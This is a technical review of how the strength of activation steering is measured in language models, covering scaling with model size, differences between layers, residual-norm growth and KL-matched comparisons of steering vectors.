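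The simple recipe is close to one that other researchers use. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) also added unscaled difference vectors and measured the change in a target token's probability, in five Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa reports that the average gain grew about 3.4-fold with size. The gains in order of size were 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.037, so the overall rise depends on the smallest model's low gain, and the 410-million-parameter model already did as well as the largest.

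### Steering that weakens with size

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found the opposite trend. They steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2 toward or away from refusing harmful requests, using the method of Panickssery and colleagues. The score was the change in how often the model picked the refusing answer in multiple-choice questions. They tried every layer, reported the peak for each model, and fitted a curve:

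y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline happens between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit three points of this shape exactly, so the good fit is no evidence for the formula. The formula also fails outside the 7B to 70B range, predicting a change of 1.66, or 166 percentage points, for a model with 1 billion parameters.

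The units could matter a lot here. Ali and colleagues kept each vector at its average natural length and added or subtracted it once, so the strength was always 1 in vector-relative units. If the vector's norm is a smaller share of the residual norm in the larger models, those models received a weaker intervention relative to their activations. Ali and colleagues suggest instead that the additional computation in larger models overwhelms the vector's effect. Knowing the ratio of the two norms in each model would help distinguish these explanations. Raj uses this ratio to report a relative strength alongside the coefficient.

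A related experiment makes it more likely that the fixed strength was at least part of the problem. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, which Ali co-authored, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B and 70B at strengths from −10 to +10. The effect on multiple-choice answers grew up to a strength of about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model, and both reached the same peak. Hao and colleagues describe the larger model's curve as a horizontally stretched version of the smaller one's. If the stretch is threefold, a strength of 1 in the 70B model has about the same effect as a strength of one third in the 8B model. Testing both at a strength of 1 would therefore make the larger model seem harder to steer, even though steering can have an equally large effect on both.

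We don't yet know whether the 70B model is harder to steer or whether the difference comes only from the units. The model may need a steering coefficient three times as large because its steering vector is a third as large relative to its residual stream. Or it may need a larger change relative to its residual stream, which would mean it really is more resistant to steering. Hao and colleagues list the ratio of vector norm to residual norm as a question for future work.

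One of their results also doesn't fit the idea that the larger model simply received a weaker push, which would be expected to do less damage. At a strength of 2, with vectors computed from 89 examples, the 70B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 8.4%, while the 8B model's rose by 3.7%.

The effect of steering also depends on how the model behaves without it. Hao and colleagues point out that a model that is already honest 95% of the time can become at most five percentage points more honest. Refusal in Llama 2 chat models has a similar ceiling. In the 13B experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without steering. Adding the vector raised it to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56. If larger models refuse more often to begin with, positive steering will look weaker in them at any dose. The ceiling can't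 explain a decline in the effect of negative steering, because the probability of refusing has plenty of room to fall.

### Do the two results conflict?

Ali and colleagues found a decline and Wu, Zhao and Chen found no clear trend, but the two findings are compatible. The audit's slope comes from Qwen3 models of up to 14B, and the estimate is uncertain enough that a decline is possible. The audit's Llama results are weak evidence of a decline. The effects were +11.0 at 1B, +13.1 at 3B, +11.0 at 8B and +4.5 at 70B, in residual-relative units and at held-out settings, although the 70B figure comes from the coarser grid.

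The two studies also measured different abilities. Ali and colleagues tested whether steering changes a choice between two answers, and it worked best at about 40% of the model's depth. In the audit, every Qwen3 model in the main analysis did best at 80%, the deepest layer the search included. That may be because the audit's score counts words closely tied to the concept, and steering at a late layer can make those words more likely without changing much else. Wu, Zhao and Chen suggest building directions from sentences that leave out the concept's name and scoring something other than words. It's quite possible that larger models are harder to steer out of a refusal but no harder to steer into mentioning Paris.

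Comparing models at their best settings may not show which is easier to steer, either. Srivastav tested several model families and found that every model had at least one combination of layer and steering strength that gave complete control over the output language. Because every model reached 100%, we can't rank them by their best results.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) avoided both the choice of unit and the ceiling in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by matching how much steering affected each model's output. They steered five Llama and Gemma models toward irrelevant topics, and adjusted the strength for each SAE feature until a model's first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average. Llama 3.3 70B then interrupted itself, started again and gave a better answer in 3.8% of cases. The other four models, which ranged from 2B to 27B parameters,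 did so in less than 1% of cases.

It seems that no change of units would remove this resistance, but it may not be due to size. McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training, and they also steered the 70B model at a shallower relative depth than the others. The result also depends on steering strength. When they used the same strength for all features in the 70B model, the recovery rate peaked at only 1.0%, because that strength was too high for some features and too low for others.

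## Why does the same strength act differently at different layers?

Residual-relative scaling corrects for the growth of the residual stream with depth, but it doesn't make steering strengths fully comparable between layers. An early change passes through most of the model, and the later layers may amplify it, undo it or be unaffected by it.

### Why the residual stream grows

Unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the outputs that layers add to the stream rarely cancel. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple derivation. If L layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared norm is

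E‖h₁ + … + h_L‖² = L

and the norm is about √L. For the next layer to change the stream substantially, its output has to be about √L long as well, which makes the stream grow faster still. If every layer adds a perpendicular vector whose length is a fixed fraction f of the current norm, each layer multiplies the norm by √(1 + f²), and the growth is exponential.

Measurements from 2023 show this pattern in GPT-2-XL, where the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. An f of about 0.3 would produce that rate. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports per-layer growth of 11% in GPT-2 small, 8% in Gemma 2 2B and 33% in Qwen3 8B for the layers it analyses. The Qwen rate would multiply the norm by about four in five layers, so it is very unlikely to hold through the whole model.

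### One vector at two depths

Suppose the residual stream has norm 50 at an early layer and 200 near the end, and a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 10. The vector's length is 20% of the stream's norm at the early layer but only 5% at the late one. After normalisation, the following attention heads and MLP therefore receive about a quarter as much of the vector at the late layer.

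The learned weights g in the normalisation step can offset some of this. *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that they grow almost steadily with depth in LLaMA-2 7B. Larger weights enlarge everything that passes through the step, so the vector's absolute contribution shrinks less than fourfold. But if the weights grow by the same factor in every dimension, they enlarge the rest of the stream just as much, and the vector's share of it stays at 5%.

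With residual-relative scaling at a strength of 0.2, the researcher would add 10 units at the early layer and 40 at the late one. Each change is then the same fraction of the stream where it is added. At the output, the early change is a smaller fraction than the late one, because later layers keep adding to the stream after the early change. The table is calculated as if those layers don't react to the vector.

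| Scaling | Layer | Length added | Relative to the stream's norm there | Relative to the norm at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, 10 units | Early (norm 50) | 10 | 20% | 5% |
| Raw, 10 units | Late (norm 200) | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| Residual-relative, 0.2 | Early (norm 50) | 10 | 20% | 5% |
| Residual-relative, 0.2 | Late (norm 200) | 40 | 20% | 20% |

When two vectors are added at different layers, raw scaling gives them the same share of the residual stream at the output, while residual-relative scaling gives them the same share where they are added. Neither unit makes strengths fully comparable across layers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* says that a residual-relative strength means the same thing at every layer, which is true only of the change at the layer where the vector is added.

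Some researchers combine residual-relative scaling with a second adjustment for depth. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, scales its vectors by each layer's median norm "so α means the same thing at every depth", but its published code also multiplies the strength by (1 − layer/31). A nominal strength of 0.30 is therefore about 0.20 of the median norm at layer 10, 0.11 at layer 20 and zero at layer 31. Steering less at late layers may be sensible given the last row of the table, but a reader who knew only α would overestimate the strength applied there.

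### What later layers do to a change

Layers in a real model respond to a change in the stream, and in some cases they greatly amplify it. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes to the stream's direction with changes to its length, both of size 5.0. By the final layer, the change in direction had grown to 123.8 and the change in length to 38.9. The difference fits with normalisation, which removes much of a change in length. Part of the growth may reflect growth in the stream itself, so working out how much each change grew relative to the stream would require the stream's norm at the layer where the change was made and at the final layer.

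Layers can also counteract a change. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both have the same length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first's contribution. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

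They suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs such large coefficients. That is plausible, but the previous layer would not normally write a steering vector, and they found that the next layer reinforces some directions while correcting others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) also found that the response depends on the direction of a change, even when the activation's norm stays constant. So a single correction factor for each layer probably wouldn't work for every steering vector.

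*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) gives more direct evidence from diffusion language models, which repeatedly refine a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. The researchers changed the model's internal estimate of how far the refinement had progressed, starting at layer 6, and read the estimate again at later layers. By the final layers, the estimate had almost returned to its original value, except after extreme changes. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found a similar asymmetry for computing faults in ordinary language models. Early and middle layers could reduce the damage, but faults in the final layers reached the output almost directly.

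A change at a late layer can also have little effect because the model has already used the activations being changed. *Line of Sight* (2025) added steering vectors of the same magnitude at the image tokens of a model that takes images and text, and found that they had less effect in deeper layers. Setting those tokens' activations to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's answers, so the model had apparently already moved the information it needed to other positions. In this case, a larger coefficient would probably not have helped.

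### The same coefficients at layers 22 and 24

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (*Look Before You Steer*, 2026) tested the same coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at several layers of Gemma 2. For each SAE feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. In the 2B model, 12% of features never reached this threshold at layer 20, and 27% never did at layer 22. At layer 24, steering made the output incoherent over so much of the coefficient range that they left the layer out of their main analysis.

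The paper reports a residual norm of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, and concludes that the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at the later layer. Whether this is right depends on v, the vector that the coefficients multiply in the paper's formula, h′ = h + αv. If v has length 1, the largest coefficient adds 27% of the norm at layer 22 but only 11% at layer 24, so the intervention was relatively weaker at layer 24 and the norms can't explain the collapse.

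The explanation is more plausible if the code also multiplies the coefficient by the residual norm. The vector at layer 24 would then be 2.5 times as long and would reach the output almost undiluted, as in the last row of the table above. But the largest coefficient would add a vector 20 times the residual norm, so incoherent output would be unsurprising. The paper uses α_max for both the top of the coefficient range and the residual norm, so it's hard to tell which version the researchers ran.

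At layer 36 of the 9B model, 46% of features never reached the threshold. Khan and colleagues attribute this to coefficients that were too small, although they explain another late-layer failure by steering that was too strong. Both explanations could be true, but their scoring makes them hard to tell apart because they detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Incoherent text that slipped past their filter would therefore count as a failure to refuse.

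Billa measured how sensitive the 2B model's logits were to small random changes at each layer. The response per unit of added length fell from 699 at layer 22 to 415 at layer 24. If the norms reported by Khan and colleagues apply here, a change of 1% of the residual norm would have a length of 0.75 at layer 22 and 1.88 at layer 24, and would move the logits by about 524 and 780. Layer 24 would then be about 40% less sensitive than layer 22 per unit of added length, but about 50% more sensitive when changes are measured relative to the residual norm. This is a rough estimate, because the norms come from the instruction-tuned version of the model and from different text.

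### A layer that interferes with steering in Qwen2.5-Math

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) found a depth effect that is hard to attribute to the choice of coefficient. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate vector at each layer, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Training could adjust each vector's length as well as its direction, so they did not have to choose a strength separately. Without steering, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3 on six mathematics benchmarks.

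| Layer with the trained vector | Average score with sampling | Average score with the likeliest token each time |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| 23 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| 24 | 21.1 | 33.4 |
| 25 | 38.2 | 40.8 |

To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at several points between layers 24 and 25. Placing the vector just after layer 25's input normalisation recovered most of the lost performance, so passing through this step had limited the vector's effect. One possible reason is that the learned weights g are small in the entries that matter for that effect.

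Weak transmission alone wouldn't explain the low scores, because a vector added after layer 24 is still in the residual stream after layer 25. If the vector didn't change what layer 25 adds to the stream, it would work as well as the same vector added one layer later. Either layer 25's response partly cancels the vector's benefit, or training failed to find the best vector. Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable drop at layers 23 and 24, so the drop seems specific to one model rather than a general effect of depth.

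Similar scores at two layers can also come from different mechanisms. The vector at Qwen's last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the unsteered model's prompt recovered about three-quarters of the gain. At the end of the model, the changes made by vectors at earlier layers had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, but about 0.21 with the change made by the last-layer vector.

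### Why Gemma behaves differently

Most current models normalise the stream before each attention block or MLP and add the block's output back without normalising it. According to *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026), Gemma 1 has this design, but Gemma 2, 3 and 4 also normalise each output before adding it. *Peri-LN* (2025) found that the stream grew exponentially with depth in the first design and more moderately in the second.

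The reason is that normalised outputs have a limited length. If no output is longer than c, the norm after n additions can't exceed

‖h₀‖ + nc

so it grows at most linearly. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves a similar linear bound on the size of the entries, and notes that no such bound exists when the model adds outputs without normalising them. The limit can still be very high, because c depends on learned weights, so it doesn't rule out the huge norms that Lim and colleagues measured in Gemma 3.

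Norms in Gemma can also differ a lot between prompts at the same layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the norm at the last token of many prompts, at a layer three-quarters of the way through each of seven models. The standard deviation was 52.7% of the mean in Gemma 2 9B and between 6% and 9% in the Llama and Qwen models. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, found values of 2.5% to 7.3% in four models. They treat the activations at a layer as points on a sphere, which would be a poor approximation for Gemma 2 9B.

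Suppose the mean norm is 100 and a researcher adds a vector of length 20. In Gemma, the vector is 42% of the norm for a prompt one standard deviation below the mean and 13% for a prompt one standard deviation above it. In a Llama model with a spread (standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) of 8%, the figures are 22% and 19%. A fixed coefficient therefore pushes Gemma strongly on some prompts and weakly on others. The spread also depends on the text, ranging from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers.

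When every prompt token is included, the spread is 100% in Gemma 2 9B, 140% in Llama 3.1 8B and 479% in Qwen2.5 7B, because the first token in the Llama and Qwen models has an extreme norm. Most steering experiments modify generated tokens, and for those the spread is only 21% in Gemma, compared with 12.5% in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the additional normalisation causes Gemma's large spread. Only one of the seven models is a Gemma, so they can't separate the effect of normalisation from other differences in design and training. Comparing Gemma 1 with Gemma 2 would be a better test. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* made that comparison for another unusual property of Gemma 4's residual stream, and found that the additional normalisation was not enough to explain it.

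### Which layers should researchers compare across models?

The simplest way to compare layers across two models is to match them by index, such as layer 20 in both. Another is to match them by fraction of total depth. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, switching from one method to the other reverses the result.

| Layers compared | Features that never reached the threshold, Gemma 2 2B | Same, Gemma 2 9B |
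|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 in both | 12% | 3% |
| About 85% of depth (layers 22 and 36) | 27% | 46% |

The larger model looks easier to steer in the first row and harder in the second. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% of the way through the 9B model, so the first row compares a late layer with a middle one. The second row is fairer in that respect, although the same coefficients may still represent different relative strengths.

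Matching layers by index makes more sense for models with a common origin and the same number of layers. Sinii and colleagues moved trained vectors between such models, keeping each vector at its original layer. Vectors from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Transfer in the other direction gave 28%, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. Even closely related models may therefore use the same layer somewhat differently.

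Some evidence supports matching layers by fraction of depth. Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at each layer, to test whether this already gave the right answer. In four models from different families, accuracy was zero for the first 70% to 80% of the layers and rose sharply in the last quarter. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found a different transition near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, where the relation between what layers add to the stream and what is already there changed abruptly.

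But the right fraction depends on the behaviour. Billa could steer Gemma 2 2B from London to Paris at layer 22 of 26 but not at layer 13, while a refusal direction worked at the middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The fraction may also shift with model size. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) found that activation changes caused by typos and similar errors accumulated later in larger Qwen2.5 models. A fixed fraction, such as the 75% that Aparin and Gaintseva used for all seven models, is a reasonable default, but it can favour one model or behaviour over another.

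Matching by function means comparing layers that do a similar job, whatever their position. Billa chose the layer where the logit lens was most accurate, which gave at least 99.7% of the best available steering effect on four of five tasks in Gemma 2 2B, but only 0.1% on the fifth, geography. Choosing with a trained version of the lens gave the best layer for geography, but did much worse on three of the other tasks. Billa also left the vectors at their natural lengths, which may grow with depth, so some of the advantage of late layers could come from longer vectors.

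"Function" can also mean several things. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* compared three measures in five models: how much the errors changed each layer, whether restoring the layer's original activations recovered the right answer, and whether a small module trained there could repair the damage. The three measures pointed to different layers. The logit lens is a sensible criterion for steering a model to name a particular word, but there is less reason to trust it for behaviours such as refusal, which can respond to steering at much earlier layers.

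## Should strength be measured inside the model or by its effect on the output?

The units so far describe the size of a change inside the model. Some researchers instead measure how much an intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities, and adjust the strength of each vector until they all change those probabilities by the same amount. This is usually the better way to test whether a steering vector does something that other vectors don't. It can't show how sensitive a model is to different vectors, because it makes the size of their effects on the output equal.

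### Changing the angle and the length

Suppose the activation h has norm r, and a researcher adds a vector of length cr in the direction v̂, which lies at an angle ψ to h. The part of h along v̂ has length r cos ψ, and the perpendicular part has length r sin ψ. The addition changes only the first part, to r(cos ψ + c), so by Pythagoras's theorem

‖h′‖ = r√((cos ψ + c)² + sin² ψ) = r√(1 + 2c cos ψ + c²)

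If v̂ is perpendicular to h, the norm becomes r√(1 + c²) and the activation turns by arctan c. With c = 0.15, it turns by 8.5 degrees and grows 1.1% longer. With c = 1, it turns by 45 degrees and grows 41% longer.

When the steering direction is perpendicular to the activation and c is small, the angle of rotation grows in proportion to c and the increase in length in proportion to c², so weak steering mostly rotates the activation and barely lengthens it. Strong steering changes both its direction and its length. Both changes depend on the starting angle between the activation and v̂. With c = 1, an activation 60 degrees away from v̂ becomes 73% longer, while one 120 degrees away keeps its length.

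In June 2026, Aparin and Gaintseva tested what each of these two changes does. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from an activation, on four datasets about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling the activations to norm 1 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Probes that received only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing, so the norm carries very little information about these concepts.

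They then controlled the two quantities separately while steering. They rotated each activation until its cosine with the steering vector reached a chosen value γ, and multiplied its norm by a factor β. Adding a perpendicular vector c times as long as the residual activation gives γ = c/√(1 + c²), so their highest γ, 0.7, corresponds to adding a vector about as long as the activation itself.

The table gives averages over models and datasets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and a ratio of 1 means steering did no damage.

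| Target cosine γ | Equivalent c, if perpendicular | Perplexity ratio, original norm | Perplexity ratio, norm × 1.2 | Task gain in points, original norm | Task gain in points, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

The angle had a large effect on both the target concept and fluency, while the norm had a large effect only on fluency, and only at high strengths. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that a single coefficient is hard to interpret because it produces a different mix of rotation and lengthening at every token. They want researchers to treat steering as an intervention with two parameters, an angle and a norm.

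The 1.8-fold improvement in the last row overstates the case for the second parameter. A model whose perplexity is 83.5 times normal is still badly broken, and at γ = 0.3, where steering had already achieved most of its benefit, the norm made almost no difference. At γ = 0.1, the longer norm roughly halved the small gain in the target concept. The norm also mattered much less when Aparin and Gaintseva steered by adding one fixed vector at every token, where restoring the original norms changed perplexity very little.

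Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept. The extra length may instead help by damping the later layers' response to an unusual activation. Making an activation 20% longer doesn't change the normalised input to the next layer, but that layer then adds its output to a longer vector. Since the model also normalises at the end, the result is the same as keeping the original norm and dividing everything the later layers add by 1.2.

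Even when the angle and the norm stay the same, the damage can differ, so researchers have to look at the output to measure it. In a further test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept both the norm and γ fixed but turned the remaining part of the activation by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average, and by 32% to 43% when they turned it toward directions in which activations normally vary a lot.

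### Matching interventions by output

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the model gives the next token y probability p(y) without steering and q(y) with it, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The sum runs over the vocabulary. KL is zero when steering changes nothing, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

A short derivation shows how KL depends on the vector. Suppose the researcher adds cv, with c small. Let g(y) be the rate at which log p(y) changes as the activation moves along v, and let k(y) be the rate at which g(y) itself changes. Then

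log q(y) ≈ log p(y) + c g(y) + ½c² k(y)

and substituting this into the definition gives

KL ≈ −c Σ p(y) g(y) − ½c² Σ p(y) k(y)

The first sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1, so any gain for some tokens is a loss for others. Differentiating that sum once more along v gives Σ p(y) k(y) = −Σ p(y) g(y)². Therefore

KL ≈ ½c² Σ p(y) g(y)² = ½c² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. The number vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities change along v. For a set of prompts, F is the average of the matrices for the individual prompts.

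Two vectors of equal norm can have very different values of vᵀFv. Suppose the model can answer only "Mary" or "John" and gives each a probability of 50%. A vector that raises the logit of "Mary" by 0.2 produces a KL of about 0.005 nats. Another vector of the same norm might raise both logits by 0.2, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the KL is zero. On a different prompt, where "Mary" already had a probability of 99%, the first vector's effect on the logits would produce a KL of only about 0.0002 nats.

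To reach a chosen KL budget κ, a researcher solves the approximation for c:

c = √(2κ / vᵀFv)

Doubling a vector's strength roughly quadruples the KL, so a vector with a quarter of another's vᵀFv has to be made twice as long to cause the same disturbance.

*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) used this formula to set intervention strength in a small network that moves through a grid. The target KL was 0.1, and the steering vectors produced 0.097 on average. Interventions based on LoRA, which trains small updates to a network's weights, averaged 0.138 and varied widely, because one of them had a sensitivity close to zero. When sensitivity is that low, the formula gives a very large strength, well outside the range where the approximation holds. The language-model studies below avoid this problem by measuring KL at several strengths instead of using the formula.

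### Is a steering vector better than a random one?

When researchers compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length, as Raj did, the steering vector may win because it disturbs the model more in general. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, published in August, therefore matched the vectors by KL. If s is a behaviour score and ∇s is the direction in which it rises fastest, then for small changes

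change in s ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, a vector gets a higher score only if it changes the behaviour more for the same amount of disturbance.

Luo and colleagues studied a vector meant to stop Qwen3 14B from agreeing with users' false claims. They compared it with 960 other vectors, adjusting all of them to produce a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. They scored each vector by how much it changed a logit difference on 128 forced-choice questions, and the tested vector raised that difference by 4.23.

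| Comparison vectors (320 of each) | 95th percentile of their effects | Number that beat the tested vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in which activations vary | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Same examples as the tested vector, with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

Luo and colleagues made the vectors in the last row by taking the same pairs of examples and randomly reversing some of the differences before averaging. The tested vector's average effect was significantly larger than those of the first two groups, but not the third, at their strict threshold of 0.01.

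The third comparison is less damaging than it looks because the four vectors that beat the tested vector were nearly copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. Within this group, the rank correlation between effect and cosine was 0.94. Reversing signs at random often leaves much of the original direction intact, and using more examples doesn't necessarily fix this. Luo and colleagues still count the comparison as a failure because they had fixed the test in advance, but they draw a narrower conclusion.

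Outperforming random directions doesn't show that the tested vector is the one direction responsible for the behaviour. Random directions achieved 26.5% of its effect on average, but vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to it achieved 73%.

The conclusion changed with the choice of comparison vectors. Luo and colleagues matched every vector by KL and ran no comparison at equal norms, so their experiment can't show whether norm matching would have led to a different conclusion. Norm matching could have made the tested vector look more special if random directions disturb this model less per unit of length.

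Some of the findings do not depend on the comparison vectors. The full test also required the tested vector to do well on the questions where it worked worst, and it failed this requirement against all three groups. A vector for switching from English to French did pass the test in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues varied whether the user was right, testing the two models with two scores each. In all four cases, steering favoured the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three it also hurt the correct answer when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the models contradict people more than it made them truthful. Adjusting its strength against random vectors would not have revealed that.

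### Two ways to describe the same activation

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compares norm matching with KL matching directly. An SAE's encoder turns an activation into a list of feature values, called a code. A second code can be made by keeping the same active features and refitting their values to reproduce the activation more accurately. Patching with the two codes gives slightly different interventions, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether these have the same effect.

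In their main task, the model had to choose between "is" and "are". They took a group of features related to grammatical number, computed how the features' values differed between a singular and a plural sentence, and added the difference to the activations for one of the sentences. They counted a "transfer" if the model then preferred the verb that fitted the other sentence. For each input, they rescaled the refitted patch to match the encoder's patch in either total norm or KL, and compared the effects on the logit difference.

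On 304 new inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the effects of the two patches differed by an average of 0.181 logits after norm matching and 0.021 after KL matching. The encoder's patch produced 175 transfers. The refitted patch failed to produce 11 of these and produced one new one after norm matching, but it reproduced every decision after KL matching.

Whether the refitted code preserves each individual decision therefore depended on the matching rule. The broader conclusion that the two codes have similar effects held under both rules. Even the larger gap of 0.181 is small compared with the encoder's median effect of 3.3 logits in an earlier set of Llama inputs, and it mattered only where the model was close to switching verbs.

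KL matching has a built-in advantage here because the full KL includes the probabilities of "is" and "are", so matching it on the same prompt partly matches the result itself. Most of the agreement remained when Zhang and colleagues left those two words out of the calculation. The gap on the Llama inputs was then 0.029, and the refitted patch lost two transfers that full KL matching had preserved.

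In a small test with "himself" and "herself" in Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues got closer agreement by matching the norm separately at each token than by matching KL. On the 24 inputs where every method worked, the gap was 0.012 for per-token matching, 0.047 for KL matching and 0.085 for matching the total norm. The refitted patches pointed in almost the same direction as the encoder's but distributed their length differently over the tokens, which a single multiplier can't correct, whichever quantity it matches. Leaving the answer words out of the KL made agreement worse than not rescaling on this task, with a gap of 0.139 on 40 inputs, compared with 0.089 without rescaling.

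Zhang and colleagues also built patches with the same norm as the encoder's patch at every token but a noticeably different direction. In Gemma 2 9B, these differed from the encoder's patch by 0.752 logits on average. Rescaling them to equal KL reduced the gap to 0.028 logits and the number of conflicting transfer decisions from 77 to 8.

These figures cover only the 478 of 504 inputs that could be matched. The other 26 started with a much larger gap, about 2 logits, so leaving them out makes KL matching look somewhat better than it was.

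Interventions with equal KL can still differ in their effect on a specific behavior. Zhang and colleagues weakened the patch to grammatical-number features until its KL fell to that of patching a random group of features, about 0.0011 nats. On the 25 inputs where this matching worked, the grammatical-number features shifted the verb preference by 0.730 logits and the random ones by 0.098. A KL-matched comparison is meant to measure this difference.

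In all these tests, agreement with the encoder shows only that two interventions behave alike. The encoder's code could still be a poor description of how the model handles grammar.

### Does the best probe also steer best?

A direction that is good for detecting a concept may not be good for steering toward it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, published in November, compared the two uses in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They started with the difference Δμ between the average activations of two classes, such as true and false answers. A probe usually works better if it also gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class. Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested a whole family of directions:

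w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ describes the variation within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, while a large λ gives the plain difference Δμ. They state λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension.

They compared all directions at equal KL on neutral sentences. For each model and concept, the KL budget was the KL that Δμ produced at a fixed fraction of the residual norm. They needed a fraction of 0.01 in Gemma 3 and 0.1 in the other two models to get similar disturbances, of roughly 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Lim and colleagues likewise found that Gemma 3 needed a much smaller residual-relative strength than other models. The KL also varied by layer. In Llama, the same fraction of 0.1 produced a KL for truthfulness of 0.0004 at layer 4 and 0.0062 at layer 28, so equalising the two would take about a fourfold difference in strength.

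Probing worked best near λ = τ, and steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the plain difference. This held for truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, and when Sadeghi and Becker varied the layer, it held in 59 of 60 combinations. It also didn't depend on the exact KL budget, since the best steering direction was always at 3τ or beyond for budgets from a quarter of the original to four times the original.

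Sadeghi and Becker didn't repeat the experiment at equal norms, but some of their measurements help estimate what would happen. At equal KL, the direction at λ = τ could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as Δμ. If the effect is roughly proportional to length, equal norms would reduce the direction's effect relative to that of Δμ by the same factor.

| Effect of the direction at λ = τ, as a share of the effect of Δμ | Equal KL (measured) | Equal norm (estimated) |
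|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.21 to 0.64 | 0.14 to 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.76 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |

The conclusion about truthfulness would hold under either matching rule, since the probe steers worse than Δμ in both cases. The choice of rule matters more for sentiment, where the probe is nearly as good as Δμ at equal KL but would probably be clearly worse at equal norms.

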